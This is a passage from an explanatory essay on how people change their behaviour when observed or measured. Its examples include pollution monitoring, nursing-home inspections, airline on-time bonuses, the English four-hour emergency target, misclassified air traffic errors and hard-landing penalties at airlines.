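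It is less clear who reduced the pollution. Zou doubts that factories coordinated it themselves, since they usually do not have last month's readings. Local governments do have the readings, and would face penalties such as losing highway funding. They can also issue pollution warnings, which ask residents to drive less and save energy. Across 6,232 warnings, Zou found that local agencies were 10% more likely to issue one on a monitored day. This would account for only about 100 of the warnings, so it can hardly explain the whole difference in pollution, but it is evidence that some agencies paid attention to the monitoring schedule.

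People can often guess when an observer will come, even without a published calendar. Inspectors visit US nursing homes unannounced, but they must come at least every 15 months, and 74% of inspections take place between 40 and 60 weeks after the last one. In *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2026) used payroll and patient records to estimate homes' effort in each week of this cycle. They based the estimate mainly on staffing, but also on how rarely homes gave residents antipsychotic drugs.

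After an inspection, effort stayed fairly high for about 20 weeks, when inspectors may return to check that the home has corrected any problems. It was lowest in the middle of the inspection cycle and rose again as the next inspection became likely. Homes in states that inspected more often increased their effort sooner, as one would expect if they were anticipating the inspectors.

Patients' survival followed the same pattern. A one-standard-deviation increase in effort was associated with 5.4% lower mortality. The researchers checked whether homes had sicker patients in the middle of the cycle, but patients' expected survival, based on their health before admission, barely changed. The researchers' model suggests that homes would make more effort on average if inspections were harder to predict.

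Staffing also jumped for about four days when the inspectors arrived. Gandhi and colleagues note that *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* (Chen and Dillender, 2025) reports the same spike. Homes probably call in extra people to help with the inspection, so a staff count taken that week would overstate normal staffing.

Hospitals may also provide better care during an inspection. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, makes unannounced visits that usually involve intense scrutiny. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared patients admitted during these visits with those admitted in the three weeks before and after. The analysis covered 1.7 million Medicare patients at 1,984 hospitals, according to Healthcare Dive. Of the patients admitted during a visit, 7.03% died within 30 days, versus 7.21% of those admitted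 in the other weeks.

Major teaching hospitals had the largest difference, 5.93% compared with 6.41%. The adjusted reduction was 0.38 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.74), so the true effect could be very small. The number of admissions did not change significantly, which is some evidence that hospitals were not turning patients away during inspections.

Nobody has established why fewer patients died during accreditation visits. Medical Xpress' *Hospital patients less likely to die when accreditation surveys are underway* (2017) quotes Jena calling a visit "an enormous fire drill" for the hospital. He had thought the distraction might make care worse. Rates of preventable pressure ulcers and non-fatal cardiac arrests did not change, and the researchers could only suggest that staff were more attentive. The lack of an explanation is a reason for caution, but a hospital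 cannot fake a patient's survival, so if the effect is real, it is more than a show for the inspectors.

### What workers hid in a phone factory

Observation can also make people work less effectively. Bernstein (2012), in *The Transparency Paradox*, studied a factory in southern China where 14,000 workers made mobile phones for well-known brands. Managers could see across floors the length of several football fields and constantly tracked output on whiteboards and computers.

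Bernstein arranged for three students who had grown up in China to join the production lines as ordinary workers. Only three managers knew who they were. The students' colleagues soon taught them quicker ways to do their jobs and warned them to use the official method whenever a manager or customer came near.

One job was to fit circuit boards with metal covers carrying barcode stickers. Under the official method, workers fitted the covers and then took every board out of the rack again to scan it. The workers instead scanned the stickers on the roll before applying them, so they handled each board only once. One of the students estimated that this way of applying the barcodes was at least four times as fast.

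The lines also had more people than management allowed. One student counted 17 workers at 13 stations meant for one worker each. When an important visitor came, the extra workers had to wait in a rest area. The hourly production figures were suspiciously perfect. A worker wrote 240 on the whiteboard each hour, apparently without looking at the computer that had the actual count.

The workers earned a flat rate, so working faster did not raise their pay. They told the students that managers did not understand the work, and that it was hard to prove the value of a new method without the kind of data managers wanted. It was easier to meet the target and say nothing. The open floor helped the workers, because they could see managers coming from far away and recognise them by the colours of the managers' hats.

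Bernstein saw output fall when managers watched a production line, which he called a "reverse Hawthorne effect". He then ran a field experiment in which some lines worked behind a curtain, and their output rose significantly and stayed higher. The novelty of the experiment might explain the initial rise, but it is a less convincing explanation for a lasting gain. The curtain may also have helped by reducing distractions.

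The hidden shortcuts are hard to distinguish from drift. Workers believed their methods caused no quality or safety problems, and they were probably right about the barcode stickers. But a flight crew that stops cross-checking altitudes could sincerely believe the same thing. If workers hide their shortcuts, engineers cannot adopt the good ones or stop the dangerous ones.

Monahan and Fisher are more optimistic about observer effects in *Benefits of 'Observer Effects'* (2010), which defends research based on watching people at work. They argue that a staged performance is informative because it shows what people think they ought to do, and that people often do not censor themselves in front of a researcher.

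In the Tanzanian study, most clinicians ordered more laboratory tests when the observer first arrived, but those at one organisation ordered fewer. Doctors on the research team already suspected the organisation of ordering tests that patients' symptoms did not justify. The head of one of its facilities confirmed that the organisation had asked clinicians to do more tests to find undetected illnesses. The clinicians' reaction to the observer suggests that they were uncomfortable with this policy.

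People can also be frank with observers. After the students at the phone factory revealed who they were, workers who trusted them described their shortcuts in great detail. Airline crews also commit many intentional violations in front of LOSA observers. But the factory workers hid these shortcuts from managers, so their frankness depended on who was asking.

These arguments are strongest when an observer wants to understand how people work, and less helpful for estimating how often something happens. The researchers could learn from the clinicians' performance that the clinicians disapproved of some tests, but they would have needed another source to find out how many unnecessary tests the clinicians ordered on a normal day.

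### When to expect a large effect

People react most when they can see someone observing them personally. In the Canadian hospital, the effect appeared only where staff could see the auditor. In Tanzania, clinicians did not change their behaviour when the team observed a colleague at the same facility.

The observer's identity probably matters too. The student in the German intensive care unit found 70% compliance, but a well-known hygiene specialist had consistently found 80–85% there over the years. The two sets of observations came from different periods, so other things may have changed. Still, the difference fits what the Korean pilots expected of examiners.

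The effect should also be larger for behaviour that people can easily change. *Updates and future directions regarding hand hygiene in the healthcare setting*, from an expert task force, lists ease of compliance as one of three factors that influence it. The others are low initial compliance, which leaves more room to improve, and a large number of opportunities to observe. Cleaning one's hands an extra time is easy. By contrast, the German staff used almost the same amount of disinfectant each time whether or not the student was there (2.91 and 2.81 millilitres), but this was already close to the recommended 3 millilitres, so they had little to correct.

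The pollution results suggest that people react more when a bad measurement would have consequences for them, since the difference was largest in counties close to the legal limit. But people who face serious consequences every day may have less room to improve when an observer arrives. In Tanzania, clinicians in private and religious facilities reacted less than those in government facilities. Leonard and Masatu think this is because they were already working closer to the best of their ability. Another possible explanation is that some clinicians did not care what the observer thought.

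People may change their behaviour when observed, even if nothing depends on it. The World Bank economist David Evans describes an experiment in India that paid some teachers bonuses if their pupils' test scores improved. Pupils in the bonus schools learned more than those in 100 comparison schools, but observers saw no difference in how the teachers behaved. The observations had no consequences for the comparison schools, and their pupils did no better than those in other schools that had received only one unannounced visit before the final test. The researchers concluded that the comparison teachers had changed their behaviour for the observers. Alternatively, the bonuses may have encouraged something useful that the observers did not record. Either way, anyone relying on the observations would have concluded that the bonuses had no effect.

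Finally, people can keep up a performance more easily for a short time. The Tanzanian clinicians needed 10 to 15 consultations to return to normal, which might take a morning. A LOSA observer who joins a crew for one flight sees only one approach, so the crew may still be on its best behaviour when the observer leaves. Frequent observation may also help. At sites that took pollution samples every third day instead of every sixth, Zou found a difference of less than 0.3%, too small to distinguish from chance. However, he found signs of gaming at the ones that were far from any site with daily monitoring.

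## How results collect just inside a threshold

Counties close to the legal pollution limit had the most reason to want clean air on monitored days, and any threshold with consequences on one side creates a similar incentive. The US Department of Transportation counts a flight as late if it reaches the gate 15 minutes or more behind schedule, and every month it ranks airlines by their share of late flights. Cutting a delay from 15 minutes to 14 makes a flight count as on time, but cutting one from 90 minutes to 60 does nothing for the airline's rank. An airline that cares about its rank should concentrate on flights that are about to be just late, even though passengers on very late flights probably need the help more.

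This is an example of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its popular wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The share of flights less than 15 minutes late is a reasonable guide to punctuality until airlines start managing flights around that number. The share can then improve while most passengers wait as long as before.

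An airline can keep a flight from being counted as 15 or more minutes late in three ways. It can improve the performance, for example by having a ground crew ready so that the aircraft parks a minute sooner. It can change the timing or classification, by adding ten minutes to the timetable or using an exemption to leave the flight out of the statistics. Or an employee can falsify the record, by writing down a 15-minute delay as 14. A better figure means that passengers reach the gate earlier only if the performance improved.

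### How to measure bunching

Bunching is an excess of results just on the acceptable side of a threshold, with a shortage just beyond it. Economists developed the usual way of measuring it to study taxpayers, whose reported incomes can collect around the points where tax rates change.

The analyst counts the results in narrow bins, fits a smooth curve to the counts outside the bins near the threshold, and extends the curve across the gap. This gives an estimate of how many results each bin would have held without the threshold. If people have only moved results across the threshold, the excess just inside it should equal the shortage just beyond it.

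Suppose an airline's software logs an event when an aircraft is more than 15 knots above its target speed at 1,000 feet on approach, as in the Airbus A319 scheme described earlier. These are invented counts of the airline's faster approaches in one year:

| Knots above target speed | Expected approaches | Observed approaches |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 270 | 270 |
| 13 | 240 | 240 |
| 14 | 210 | 235 |
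| 15 | 180 | 275 |
| 16 | 150 | 60 |
| 17 | 120 | 90 |
| 18 | 90 | 90 |
| 19 | 60 | 60 |
| 20 | 30 | 30 |

Outside 14 to 17 knots, the observed counts fall by 30 with each additional knot, so a straight line gives the expected counts within that range. There are 25 + 95 = 120 more approaches than expected at 14 and 15 knots, and 90 + 30 = 120 fewer at 16 and 17 knots. Crews apparently slowed about 120 approaches just enough to avoid an event. The airline logs 27% fewer events than expected (330 instead of 450), although those 120 aircraft were on average only about 1.5 knots slower than they would have been.

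A general improvement could produce a similar number of events. If every crew had flown one knot slower than in the expected column, the airline would have logged 300 events, but the counts would still have declined smoothly from one row to the next. Analysts can distinguish these cases from the full distribution, but not from the event rate alone.

A straight line is rarely good enough for real data. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, measured bunching in hospital waiting times with the equation:

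c_j = β₀ + β₁w_j + β₂w_j² + … + β₁₀w_j¹⁰ + γ_j + u_j

Here c_j is the number of patients in bin j, w_j is the waiting time for that bin, and u_j is random error. The term γ_j is zero except in the bins near the threshold, where it captures whatever the curve does not explain. The curve without γ_j is the expected distribution. The researchers chose the lower edge of the affected range by eye and moved the upper edge outwards until the excess and the shortage were equal. Because they set the range this way, the equality is not independent evidence that people moved results across the threshold.

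Bunching can have other causes. People round numbers, so records kept by hand will have too many results at 5, 10 and 15. A rule can also create a natural target. US aircraft must not exceed 250 knots below 10,000 feet, so many pilots set exactly 250, and a spike there reflects compliance. Some bunching also reflects a real improvement in borderline cases. An analyst can check for similar spikes at values that carry no consequences, or find out whether the bunching began when the threshold started to carry them.

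### Flights about to be 15 minutes late

The airline ranking allows an unusually precise test, because airlines have to report when each flight lands as well as when it reaches the gate. Forbes, Lederman and Tombe (2011), in *Quality Disclosure and Gaming*, analysed about three million flights from 1995 to 1998. They estimated each flight's delay at the gate by adding the aircraft's usual taxi time to its touchdown time, then checked whether aircraft taxied in faster when the expected delay was just over the threshold.

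In February 1995 Continental, an early user of LOSA, began paying every full-time employee $65 for each month in which it ranked among the top five of ten airlines. After the bonus began, Continental aircraft heading for a delay of 15 to 16 minutes taxied in 13% (about 47 seconds) faster than those heading for a delay of less than 10 minutes. They were also 11 percentage points more likely to arrive exactly one minute earlier than expected, which normally happened about 20% of the time. TWA started a similar scheme in June 1996 and had similar results.

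Flights heading for delays of 25 minutes or more took significantly longer to taxi in than those near the threshold. If employees had simply been hurrying late flights, they would have hurried the very late ones at least as much. After each bonus began, more of the airline's flights also arrived exactly 14 minutes late, and fewer arrived 15 minutes late.

The researchers found no such pattern at airlines without a bonus, although these appeared in the same public ranking. Three more airlines introduced bonuses after 2000, again without any sign of gaming. Their schemes paid only for first or second place in a ranking that had grown to between 17 and 20 airlines. Hawaiian and Aloha, which flew from uncongested airports, held first place in 98% of the months between November 2003 and the end of 2010. Employees at American and US Airways earned no bonuses in the first year. A threshold seems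 to change what staff do only if they can influence the result and have a realistic chance of gaining from it.

It is still surprising that a company-wide bonus had this effect. The American Economic Association's *How do firms respond to quality disclosure requirements?* (2015) points out that the rankings are based on about 500,000 flights a month, so any one gate crew could have left the effort to others. The bonuses may have worked because the airlines made other changes at the same time. Continental, for example, replaced or moved the senior manager at every airport.

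Some of the missing minutes of delay may reflect inaccurate reporting rather than earlier arrivals. Three airlines in the ranking reported all their delays by hand, and they recorded almost 10% of their flights as arriving at exactly the scheduled minute. In the combined data for all ten airlines, reported delays spiked at most multiples of five minutes, but the spike expected at 15 minutes was at 14.

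Continental and TWA probably reported some of their aircraft by hand and others automatically. To separate them, Forbes and colleagues classified an aircraft as manual if more than 5% of its flights in any year had a reported delay of exactly zero. This identified 85 of Continental's 441 aircraft and 22 of TWA's 241. Taxi times shortened more on these aircraft, as expected if employees were shaving minutes off the recorded times. They also shortened on the others, so at least some flights really did reach the gate sooner.

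Although these selective reductions benefited passengers little, simulations suggest they could raise an airline by at least one place in the ranking. The researchers found no evidence that other flights suffered, but they could not rule it out, because a ground crew that hurries to one aircraft might have come from any of several others. A comparison of pairs of aircraft that landed at the same airport in the same minute supports the main result at Continental. At TWA, however, the pattern in those pairs was stronger before the bonus than after, so the evidence that the bonus caused the pattern is less consistent there.

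Airlines can also improve their figures without any bunching, so a smooth distribution of delays doesn't prove that nobody has managed them. GAO's *Airlines On Time Performance*, an audit for the US Congress, found that airlines had adjusted their scheduled flight times to improve their on-time results. A longer scheduled time makes every flight on the route less late by the same amount, which keeps the distribution smooth. Airlines could also exclude flights with mechanical problems until the Department of Transportation ended the practice in 1995.

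### The four-hour target in emergency departments

Since 2004, English hospitals have had to admit, transfer or discharge nearly all emergency patients within four hours of arrival. The government first set the target at 98% of patients and lowered it to 95% in 2010. NHS England's *Busiest summer ever for NHS but A&Es see record numbers* (2026) shows that the measure is still in use.

Hospitals had strong reasons to meet the target. In 2011/12, a hospital that missed it in a given week paid a fine of about $300 for each patient who had stayed too long, more than twice the average payment of $140 for treating a patient. Managers who kept missing the target risked losing their jobs. Computer systems warned doctors when a patient had been there for three hours, in some departments by lighting up the patient's name.

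Gruber and colleagues examined 24.7 million visits to 184 emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013. They found a very large spike in patients leaving just before the four-hour target. They estimate that the target affected patients who stayed between three hours and about six hours and forty minutes, shortening their stays by an average of 21 minutes. Patients who left before the limit but would otherwise have stayed past it had their stays shortened by an average of 59 minutes.

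Hospitals could have produced the spike by falsifying the times. In honest records, each last digit from 0 to 9 should be equally likely, so too many times ending in the same digit would suggest that somebody had altered them. By this test, less than 1% of the records were suspicious. The researchers also note that 23% of hospitals missed the target by less than two percentage points. A hospital willing to falsify records would probably have altered a few more to avoid the fine.

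Staff did reclassify some patients. Admitting a patient to a ward stops the clock, even if the patient then waits there instead of in the emergency department. The target raised the probability of admission by 4.6 percentage points, or about 12%, but did not significantly increase the number of procedures patients received or their length of stay. The researchers conclude that many of these admissions were placeholders. The additional admissions still raised the average amount the government paid for inpatient care by $126, or about 5%.

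The researchers also predicted how long each new arrival would stay and compared this with the queue ahead. New arrivals likely to need between three and four hours waited longer when many other patients were about to reach four hours, which suggests that doctors had turned to the patients nearest the limit. This is displacement, a shift of effort from one part of the work to another because of how the work is measured. Patients with shorter expected stays did not seem to wait longer.

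The four-hour target seems to have saved lives, even though all of this makes it look like a bad target. Comparing death rates before and after the four-hour mark would be misleading, because sicker patients generally take longer to treat. Hurrying some of them through adds sicker people to the group that leaves just before four hours, which should raise that group's death rate. Gruber and colleagues estimated what the rate would have been if only this mix of patients had changed. The actual death rate within 30 days was 0.4 percentage points lower, a reduction of 14%. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2023), the published version, gives the same percentage.

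This calculation assumes that hospitals did not choose healthier patients to hurry. The researchers checked this using facts the hospital could not change, such as a patient's age and whether they had come by ambulance, and found no sign of such selection. Judging by past medical records, the hurried patients were, if anything, slightly less healthy, which would make the estimated benefit too small.

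The lower death rate is more likely due to faster treatment than to the additional admissions. Waiting times and deaths both fell most for patients with the most serious diagnoses, but admissions did not rise more for these patients than for others. On days when full wards made it harder to admit people, the target produced fewer extra admissions but about the same reduction in deaths. In a summary for VoxEU, the researchers acknowledge that this part of their evidence is not causal.

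Scimex's *When emergency department wait times exceed 5 hours, more people die* describes a separate study of five million UK admissions, which found one additional death for every 82 patients who waited six to eight hours for a bed. Those waits were well beyond the four-hour limit, and patients who wait that long may differ in other ways from patients admitted sooner.

No systematic data on waiting times exist from before the target, so researchers cannot directly compare the two periods. Gruber and colleagues instead estimated what would happen if the government removed the four-hour limit while hospitals kept the same staff and computers. Their result is good evidence that the pressure of the limit helped some patients, but it does not measure the effect of the whole policy. The same departments used admissions to stop the clock and apparently treated seriously ill people sooner, so bunching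 is not always safe to ignore or always a sign of wasted effort.

### Misclassified errors at Dallas–Fort Worth

At Dallas–Fort Worth, managers kept the number of recorded air traffic errors down by misclassifying events. Controllers in the local radar facility normally had to keep aircraft at least 3 miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. The facility was supposed to record an operational error if a controller let two aircraft get closer than 90% of the minimum, a pilot deviation if a pilot was responsible, and a non-event if the aircraft had been far enough apart. The facility's own managers chose the classification.

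After whistleblowers complained, the inspector general of the US Department of Transportation had investigators review hundreds of hours of radar and voice recordings. Scovel (2008), in *Alleged Cover-up of Operational Errors at DFW TRACON*, reports that managers misclassified 62 events between November 2005 and July 2007, recording 39 as pilot deviations and 23 as non-events. Fifty-two of the 62 were operational errors, and 15 of those belonged in the two most serious categories.

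Over four and a half months in 2007, the Dallas–Fort Worth facility reported 32 pilot deviations, 8 of which (25%) should have been classified as operational errors. At similar facilities in the rest of the country, 14 out of 533 (about 3%) were misclassified. Investigators checked only a sample of the recordings from those other facilities, so 3% may be too low, but chance is a poor explanation for the difference. Over a longer period, 37 of 129 pilot deviations at Dallas–Fort Worth were misclassified.

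Managers could choose among the airport's three radar sensors, whose measurements of the same event could differ by as much as 300 feet. They often used a sensor that showed enough separation instead of the one that had supplied the controller's screen. In other cases they recorded a non-event on the grounds that the pilots and controller had coordinated before the aircraft came too close, although the recordings showed that they coordinated afterwards.

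This was the second investigation of the facility in three years. The first had found that since 1996, supervisors had taken controllers' word on whether they had made an error instead of replaying the recordings. The FAA fixed that problem after the report, and managers began investigating suspected errors, but they mislabeled many of them, so those errors still went uncounted.

Scovel considered the evidence of intent compelling but could not establish a specific motive. Two managers said they thought it was their job to find a way, within the rules, to avoid blaming the controller. The Office of Special Counsel, the federal agency that received the whistleblowers' complaints, was more definite. It told the President that managers had misclassified events to record fewer controller errors. The person responsible for quality assurance was in a poor position to object, because they reviewed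 the decisions of the same managers who evaluated their performance.

Investigators could not have found any of this from the facility's error count. They needed the original radar data, which the FAA generally destroyed after 45 days. Scovel recommended software that automatically detects every loss of separation, but this would solve only part of the problem. Lowe, Pfleiderer and Chidester (2012), in *Perceptions and Efficacy of Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) Programs*, note that controllers on long-distance routes had worked under such software for more than 20 years and called it the "snitch patch". The software alerted managers each time, but they still decided whether the controller or the pilot was to blame.

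### Do pilots fly to the limits?

Bunching could occur in flight data monitoring because the thresholds are precise, pilots can learn them, and the recorder runs on every flight. But in a non-punitive programme, a pilot has much less to gain from staying just inside a limit than a Continental employee had from an on-time flight.

Lowe and colleagues studied a programme at an FAA office with about 180 pilots. They analysed 5,194 flights by its Learjet 60 aircraft from July 2006 to November 2010. They chose two common exceedances whose definitions had not changed: a high rate of descent between 400 and 1,200 feet above the ground, and excessive speed below 10,000 feet. The office regularly sent its pilots reports on recent exceedances, with an explanation of the risk and advice on how to avoid it.

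Both exceedance rates fell throughout the programme. To test whether the reports contributed, the researchers controlled for the general trend and the influence of earlier months, then looked for a lasting change after each report. A statistically significant drop followed five of the 11 reports that mentioned high descent rates and two of the nine that mentioned excessive speed. No significant increase followed any report. The timing is some evidence that pilots were responding to the reports, although there was no comparison group.

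It is not clear how the pilots responded. Suppose the descent rate limit was 1,200 feet per minute and a pilot used to descend at 1,300. After reading a report, the pilot might plan the descent earlier and come down at 800, or might watch the instruments and hold 1,190. Either change removes the exceedance, but the first leaves a much larger margin. The researchers withheld the monthly rates to protect confidentiality and did not publish the distribution of descent rates, so their results are consistent with both better flying and flying just inside the limit.

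The reports gave pilots reasons and advice as well as numbers, which makes it more plausible that many really did fly better. The office also had strong protections against using the data for discipline, but not every pilot trusted them. Of the 83 who answered a questionnaire, 46% worried that somebody would use the data to discipline them, and 45% worried about enforcement action. Some pilots may therefore feel safer staying just inside a limit, even in a programme that promises not to punish anyone.

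Other evidence of falling event rates has the same weakness. GE Aerospace's *Intro to FDM and FOQA* (2025) compares the event rates of operators in a monitoring programme with those in their first year. The rates differ by 11% in the third year, 23% in the fifth and 41% after ten years or more, presumably all reductions. Operators that stay in a programme for ten years may also be unusually committed to safety, so they are not a fair sample of all those that joined.

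The direct claim that pilots steer their results comes from a pseudonymous post on a pilots' forum, *FOQA erroneous detections* (Dan Winterland, 2017). Winterland alleged that some Chinese airlines gave pilots demerit points based on flight data and docked their pay. According to the post, pilots there knew the monitored parameters and would "fly to them", and they also knew what they could get away with because nobody monitored it. One would expect this from the airline bonuses, since the consequences were personal and the pilots controlled the result. But this is one person's allegation, with no flight data behind it. Neither the post nor the Learjet study measured the alleged bunching near flight data thresholds.

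Airlines could already measure this effect, because their software can save values from every flight. An airline could plot the speed of each approach at 1,000 feet and look for an excess of approaches just below its threshold. Pilots cannot control their speed to the knot, especially in gusty air, so any excess would probably spread over several knots and be harder to see than a spike in flight delays.

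Changing the threshold would be a better test. If an airline lowered its limit from 15 knots above the target speed to 12 and told its pilots, bunching caused by the limit should move down too, while a peak caused by rounding or by the aircraft's handling should stay where it was. The airline could also compare speeds at 1,000 feet with speeds at 800. If crews were slowing down only for the measurement, some would let the speed rise again afterwards. The hard-landing limit would be particularly useful to examine, because a pilot who tries too hard to stay inside it can make the landing more dangerous.

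## Hard-landing penalties and the risks they can shift

A pilot can usually soften a landing by holding the aircraft just above the runway for a few more seconds, but it then touches down further along, with less room to stop. If an airline penalises firm landings and cares less about long ones, its pilots have a reason to do this. This is another example of displacement, but here the risk moves within a single landing, from the touchdown to the stop.

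### What the accelerometer measures

Engineers design landing gear and airframes for a certain sink rate, the speed at which the aircraft is descending when its wheels touch the runway. *Perceived Risk* (Brown, 2024), a presentation by a Boeing safety director, gives this rate as 10 feet per second for Boeing aircraft. A landing above that rate is a hard landing, because the loads may have exceeded the structure's design limits.

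Some airlines judge landings by peak vertical acceleration instead. This is the highest reading from an accelerometer in the aircraft, in multiples of g, the acceleration due to gravity. A parked aircraft reads 1 g. In a simplified model, where the wings still carry the aircraft's weight and the landing gear stops the descent at a steady rate, the reading at touchdown is:

1 + v² / (2gs)

Here v is the sink rate and s is the distance over which the gear stops the descent. At 6 feet per second, the reading is 1.45 g if the gear takes 1.25 feet to stop the descent and 1.56 g if it takes 1 foot. An airline with a limit of 1.5 g would log only the second landing, although both had the same sink rate.

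Real readings vary for other reasons too. The airframe bends, so its parts accelerate differently, and the accelerometer measures acceleration at only one point. It also picks up vibration, for example when the spoilers (panels on top of the wings) rise and shift the aircraft's weight onto its wheels. Modern aircraft can measure sink rate directly, but earlier ones relied on accelerometers.

Manufacturers introduced accelerometer thresholds to help engineers decide when to inspect an aircraft. If a crew suspects a hard landing, engineers have to check the structure, which is slow and expensive and can introduce risks. A low enough reading allows the airline to skip the inspection. Manufacturers have to set the threshold cautiously, because an unnecessary inspection costs money but missed damage could cause an accident. A reading above the threshold is therefore a reason to inspect the aircraft,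 but it does not establish that the landing was hard or that the pilot flew badly.

Some airlines nevertheless used the reading to assess pilots, and set limits far below the manufacturer's. Jeon and Kim (2024), in *Research on Statistical Analysis of Vertical Acceleration Events during Aircraft Landing*, counted any landing at 1.5 g or more as an event, whereas the A320's manufacturer uses 2.6 g to identify a hard landing. They wanted to study the early signs of hard landings. A low limit suits that purpose because it provides many more cases, but it is a poor reason to punish a pilot for a single landing.

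### What a few seconds of floating cost

Pilots flare just before touchdown, raising the nose to slow the descent. Jeon and Kim analysed about 340,000 A320 flights at one airline and identified a late flare and a low approach path as the main causes of high readings. A pilot worried about the reading can therefore start the flare earlier or hold it longer, which makes the aircraft float along the runway before touching down.

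An aircraft that stays in the air for t extra seconds at a groundspeed of v knots touches down about 1.69 × v × t feet farther along the runway. At 140 knots, it covers 236 feet every second, so three extra seconds add about 710 feet (216 metres).

The aircraft slows a little as it floats, so it recovers some of this distance. Suppose it loses 1.5 knots per second in the air, compared with 4.7 knots per second under braking. In three seconds it would travel about 700 feet and slow from 140 knots to 135.5, which would shorten the braking distance from about 3,490 feet to 3,270. The net loss would be about 480 feet of runway.

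One such landing is not normally dangerous. Rules from China's transport ministry (交通运输部) generally bar an airliner from taking off unless it could land and stop within 60% of the runway available at its destination. On an 8,000-foot runway, that leaves a reserve of 3,200 feet, and the float in this example uses 15% of it. The danger is greater if the aircraft also arrives too high or too fast, or if the runway is slippery, because these use up the same reserve.

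Airlines can also monitor long landings, but this may not remove the incentive to float. Suppose an airline logs any touchdown beyond 3,000 feet and a pilot normally touches down at 1,500. The pilot could float for about six more seconds without triggering an event. The penalty for a firm landing would still encourage the pilot to do so, and the long-landing limit would only discourage floating past 3,000 feet.

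### Boeing's study and the ICAO paper

Brown reports a Boeing study of 570,000 flights by operators of the 737 NG and 737 MAX. Peak acceleration was below the inspection threshold in 99.97% of the landings and reached it in only about 170. The threshold is below the level of a hard landing, so there were probably even fewer hard landings. Brown argues that people overestimate the danger of hard landings because everyone on board can feel a firm one.

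Pilots also reported landings as hard when they were not. According to Brown, many admit to doing this because they fear that the airline will later find a hard landing in the data and suspect them of covering it up.

The study is good evidence that very few landings come near the structural limit, but it does not include data on where the aircraft touched down. It also cannot establish that airlines worry too much about hard landings. If pilots were already trying to avoid firm landings, partly because of penalties, their efforts would have helped keep the number near the limit low.

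Airlines have reasons to prevent hard landings. Flight Safety Digest's *Stabilized Approach and Flare Are Keys to Avoiding Hard Landings* (2004) notes that they often cause substantial damage and are sometimes fatal. Jeon and Kim cite International Air Transport Association figures in which hard landings made up about 13% of accidents, while excursions, in which an aircraft leaves the runway or taxiway, made up 25%. An airline that reduced hard landings by making overruns more likely could easily end up less safe.

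A working group prepared ICAO's *Focused Discussion* (2024) with Boeing for a regional safety meeting in Bangkok. The group states in the summary that the excessive focus on hard landings, together with fear of punishment, "has led to longer landing distances" and a greater risk of runway excursions. It makes much the same claim in the introduction but is more cautious in the discussion that follows, where it writes that disproportionate penalties can shift pilots' attention towards landing softly, which "may lead to" unstable approaches, long flares and missed touchdown zones. The group recommends that airlines stop using peak acceleration as a safety indicator and leave it out of schemes that score pilots.

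The paper draws on the same Boeing analysis as Brown's presentation, so the two are not independent evidence. Boeing is a strong authority on what the inspection threshold means, but not necessarily on how pilots respond to penalties. Neither document includes a controlled comparison of landings under punitive and non-punitive policies. Jeon and Kim also warn that fining captains could lead to longer flares, but they did not test this.

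Such a comparison would have to account for differences between airports. *地理环境因子对民航飞行“接地距离远”超限事件影响分析* (Ran, Sun and Liu, 2024), a Chinese study, found that the frequency of long-landing exceedances was significantly correlated with an airport's elevation, terrain, air pressure and temperature. Elevation matters partly because an aircraft flies faster in thin air at the same indicated airspeed. At 7,000 feet, an indicated 140 knots is a ground speed of about 155 knots in still air, so three seconds of floating would cover nearly 80 feet more than at sea level. An airline that serves many mountain airports could therefore have more long landings than its competitors, whatever its policy on penalties.

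### The Mangalore accident

On 22 May 2010, an Air India Express Boeing 737-800 from Dubai ran off the end of the hilltop runway at Mangalore and fell into a gorge, killing 158 of the 166 people on board. *Report on Accident to Air India Express Boeing 737-800 Aircraft VT-AXV* (Gokhale, 2010) gives the findings of the court of inquiry, which examined the airline's hard-landing policy in detail.

The airline's flight safety department called pilots in for counselling if a landing exceeded 1.65 g. The manufacturer's maintenance manual gave a figure of 2.1 g, to be read together with other data. Witnesses also told the court that an official of the Indian regulator, the Directorate General of Civil Aviation (DGCA), had verbally instructed airlines to report landings of 1.8 g or more.

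Counselling was not formally a punishment, but pilots testified that it could damage their careers. Some felt humiliated because the crew schedule, which their colleagues could read, listed the sessions. Some pilots also described anxiety and possible stress while trying to land within the limit.

In March 2010, two months before the accident, the department called in the flight's captain, Zlatko Glusica, about a landing the previous December that had registered 1.9 g. It was his first such event, and the first officer had been flying. The head of flight safety described the session as friendly, but colleagues said it upset Glusica.

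At Mangalore the aircraft crossed the start of the runway at about 200 feet and 164 knots, when it should have been at 50 feet and 144 knots. It floated, touched one wheel down about 4,500 feet along the runway, bounced slightly and finally came down at about 5,200 feet, with about 2,800 feet of runway left.

The court explicitly rejected the counselling as a contributing factor, so its findings do not support the idea that Glusica floated because he feared another session. It attributed the accident to his failure to abandon the approach despite three calls from the first officer to go around and repeated warnings from the aircraft. Glusica had also been asleep for much of the flight, which may have impaired his judgement.

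The court argued that no prudent pilot would try for a smooth touchdown after such a high and fast approach. It also reasoned that even if the pilot had stopped safely, the flight data would have exposed the bad approach and he would have been reprimanded. The second argument works only if he was thinking clearly about the consequences, which is doubtful because he may have been only half awake.

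The physical evidence is more convincing. The aircraft's speed had caused its flaps to retract partly, and the court believed that their extending again close to the ground prolonged the float. The recorder registered 1.5 g when both main wheels were down, so this was not an especially gentle landing. A Boeing test pilot told the inquiry that maximum braking and reverse thrust from touchdown could still have stopped the aircraft on the runway, though the court cautioned that ordinary crews cannot be expected to match test results. Glusica instead began to brake and then tried to take off again.

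Mangalore is therefore good evidence that a low limit worried pilots, but it does little to show that the limit caused an overrun. The court still criticised the airline for counselling a pilot over a single landing within the manufacturer's limit.

The DGCA had acted months before the inquiry finished. Lok Sabha's *Correct Landing Procedures* (2010), a minister's answer in the Indian parliament, dates the regulator's circular on landings to 1 June, ten days after the accident. Press Information Bureau's *DGCA issues fresh directives to all aircraft operators* (2010) quotes the regulator as saying that a particular g value "is no measure of a good landing". The regulator told pilots to aim for the correct speed and touchdown zone, and airlines to avoid setting limits much lower than the manufacturer's. It warned that cushioning an otherwise decent landing could delay touchdown and even cause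 a runway excursion.

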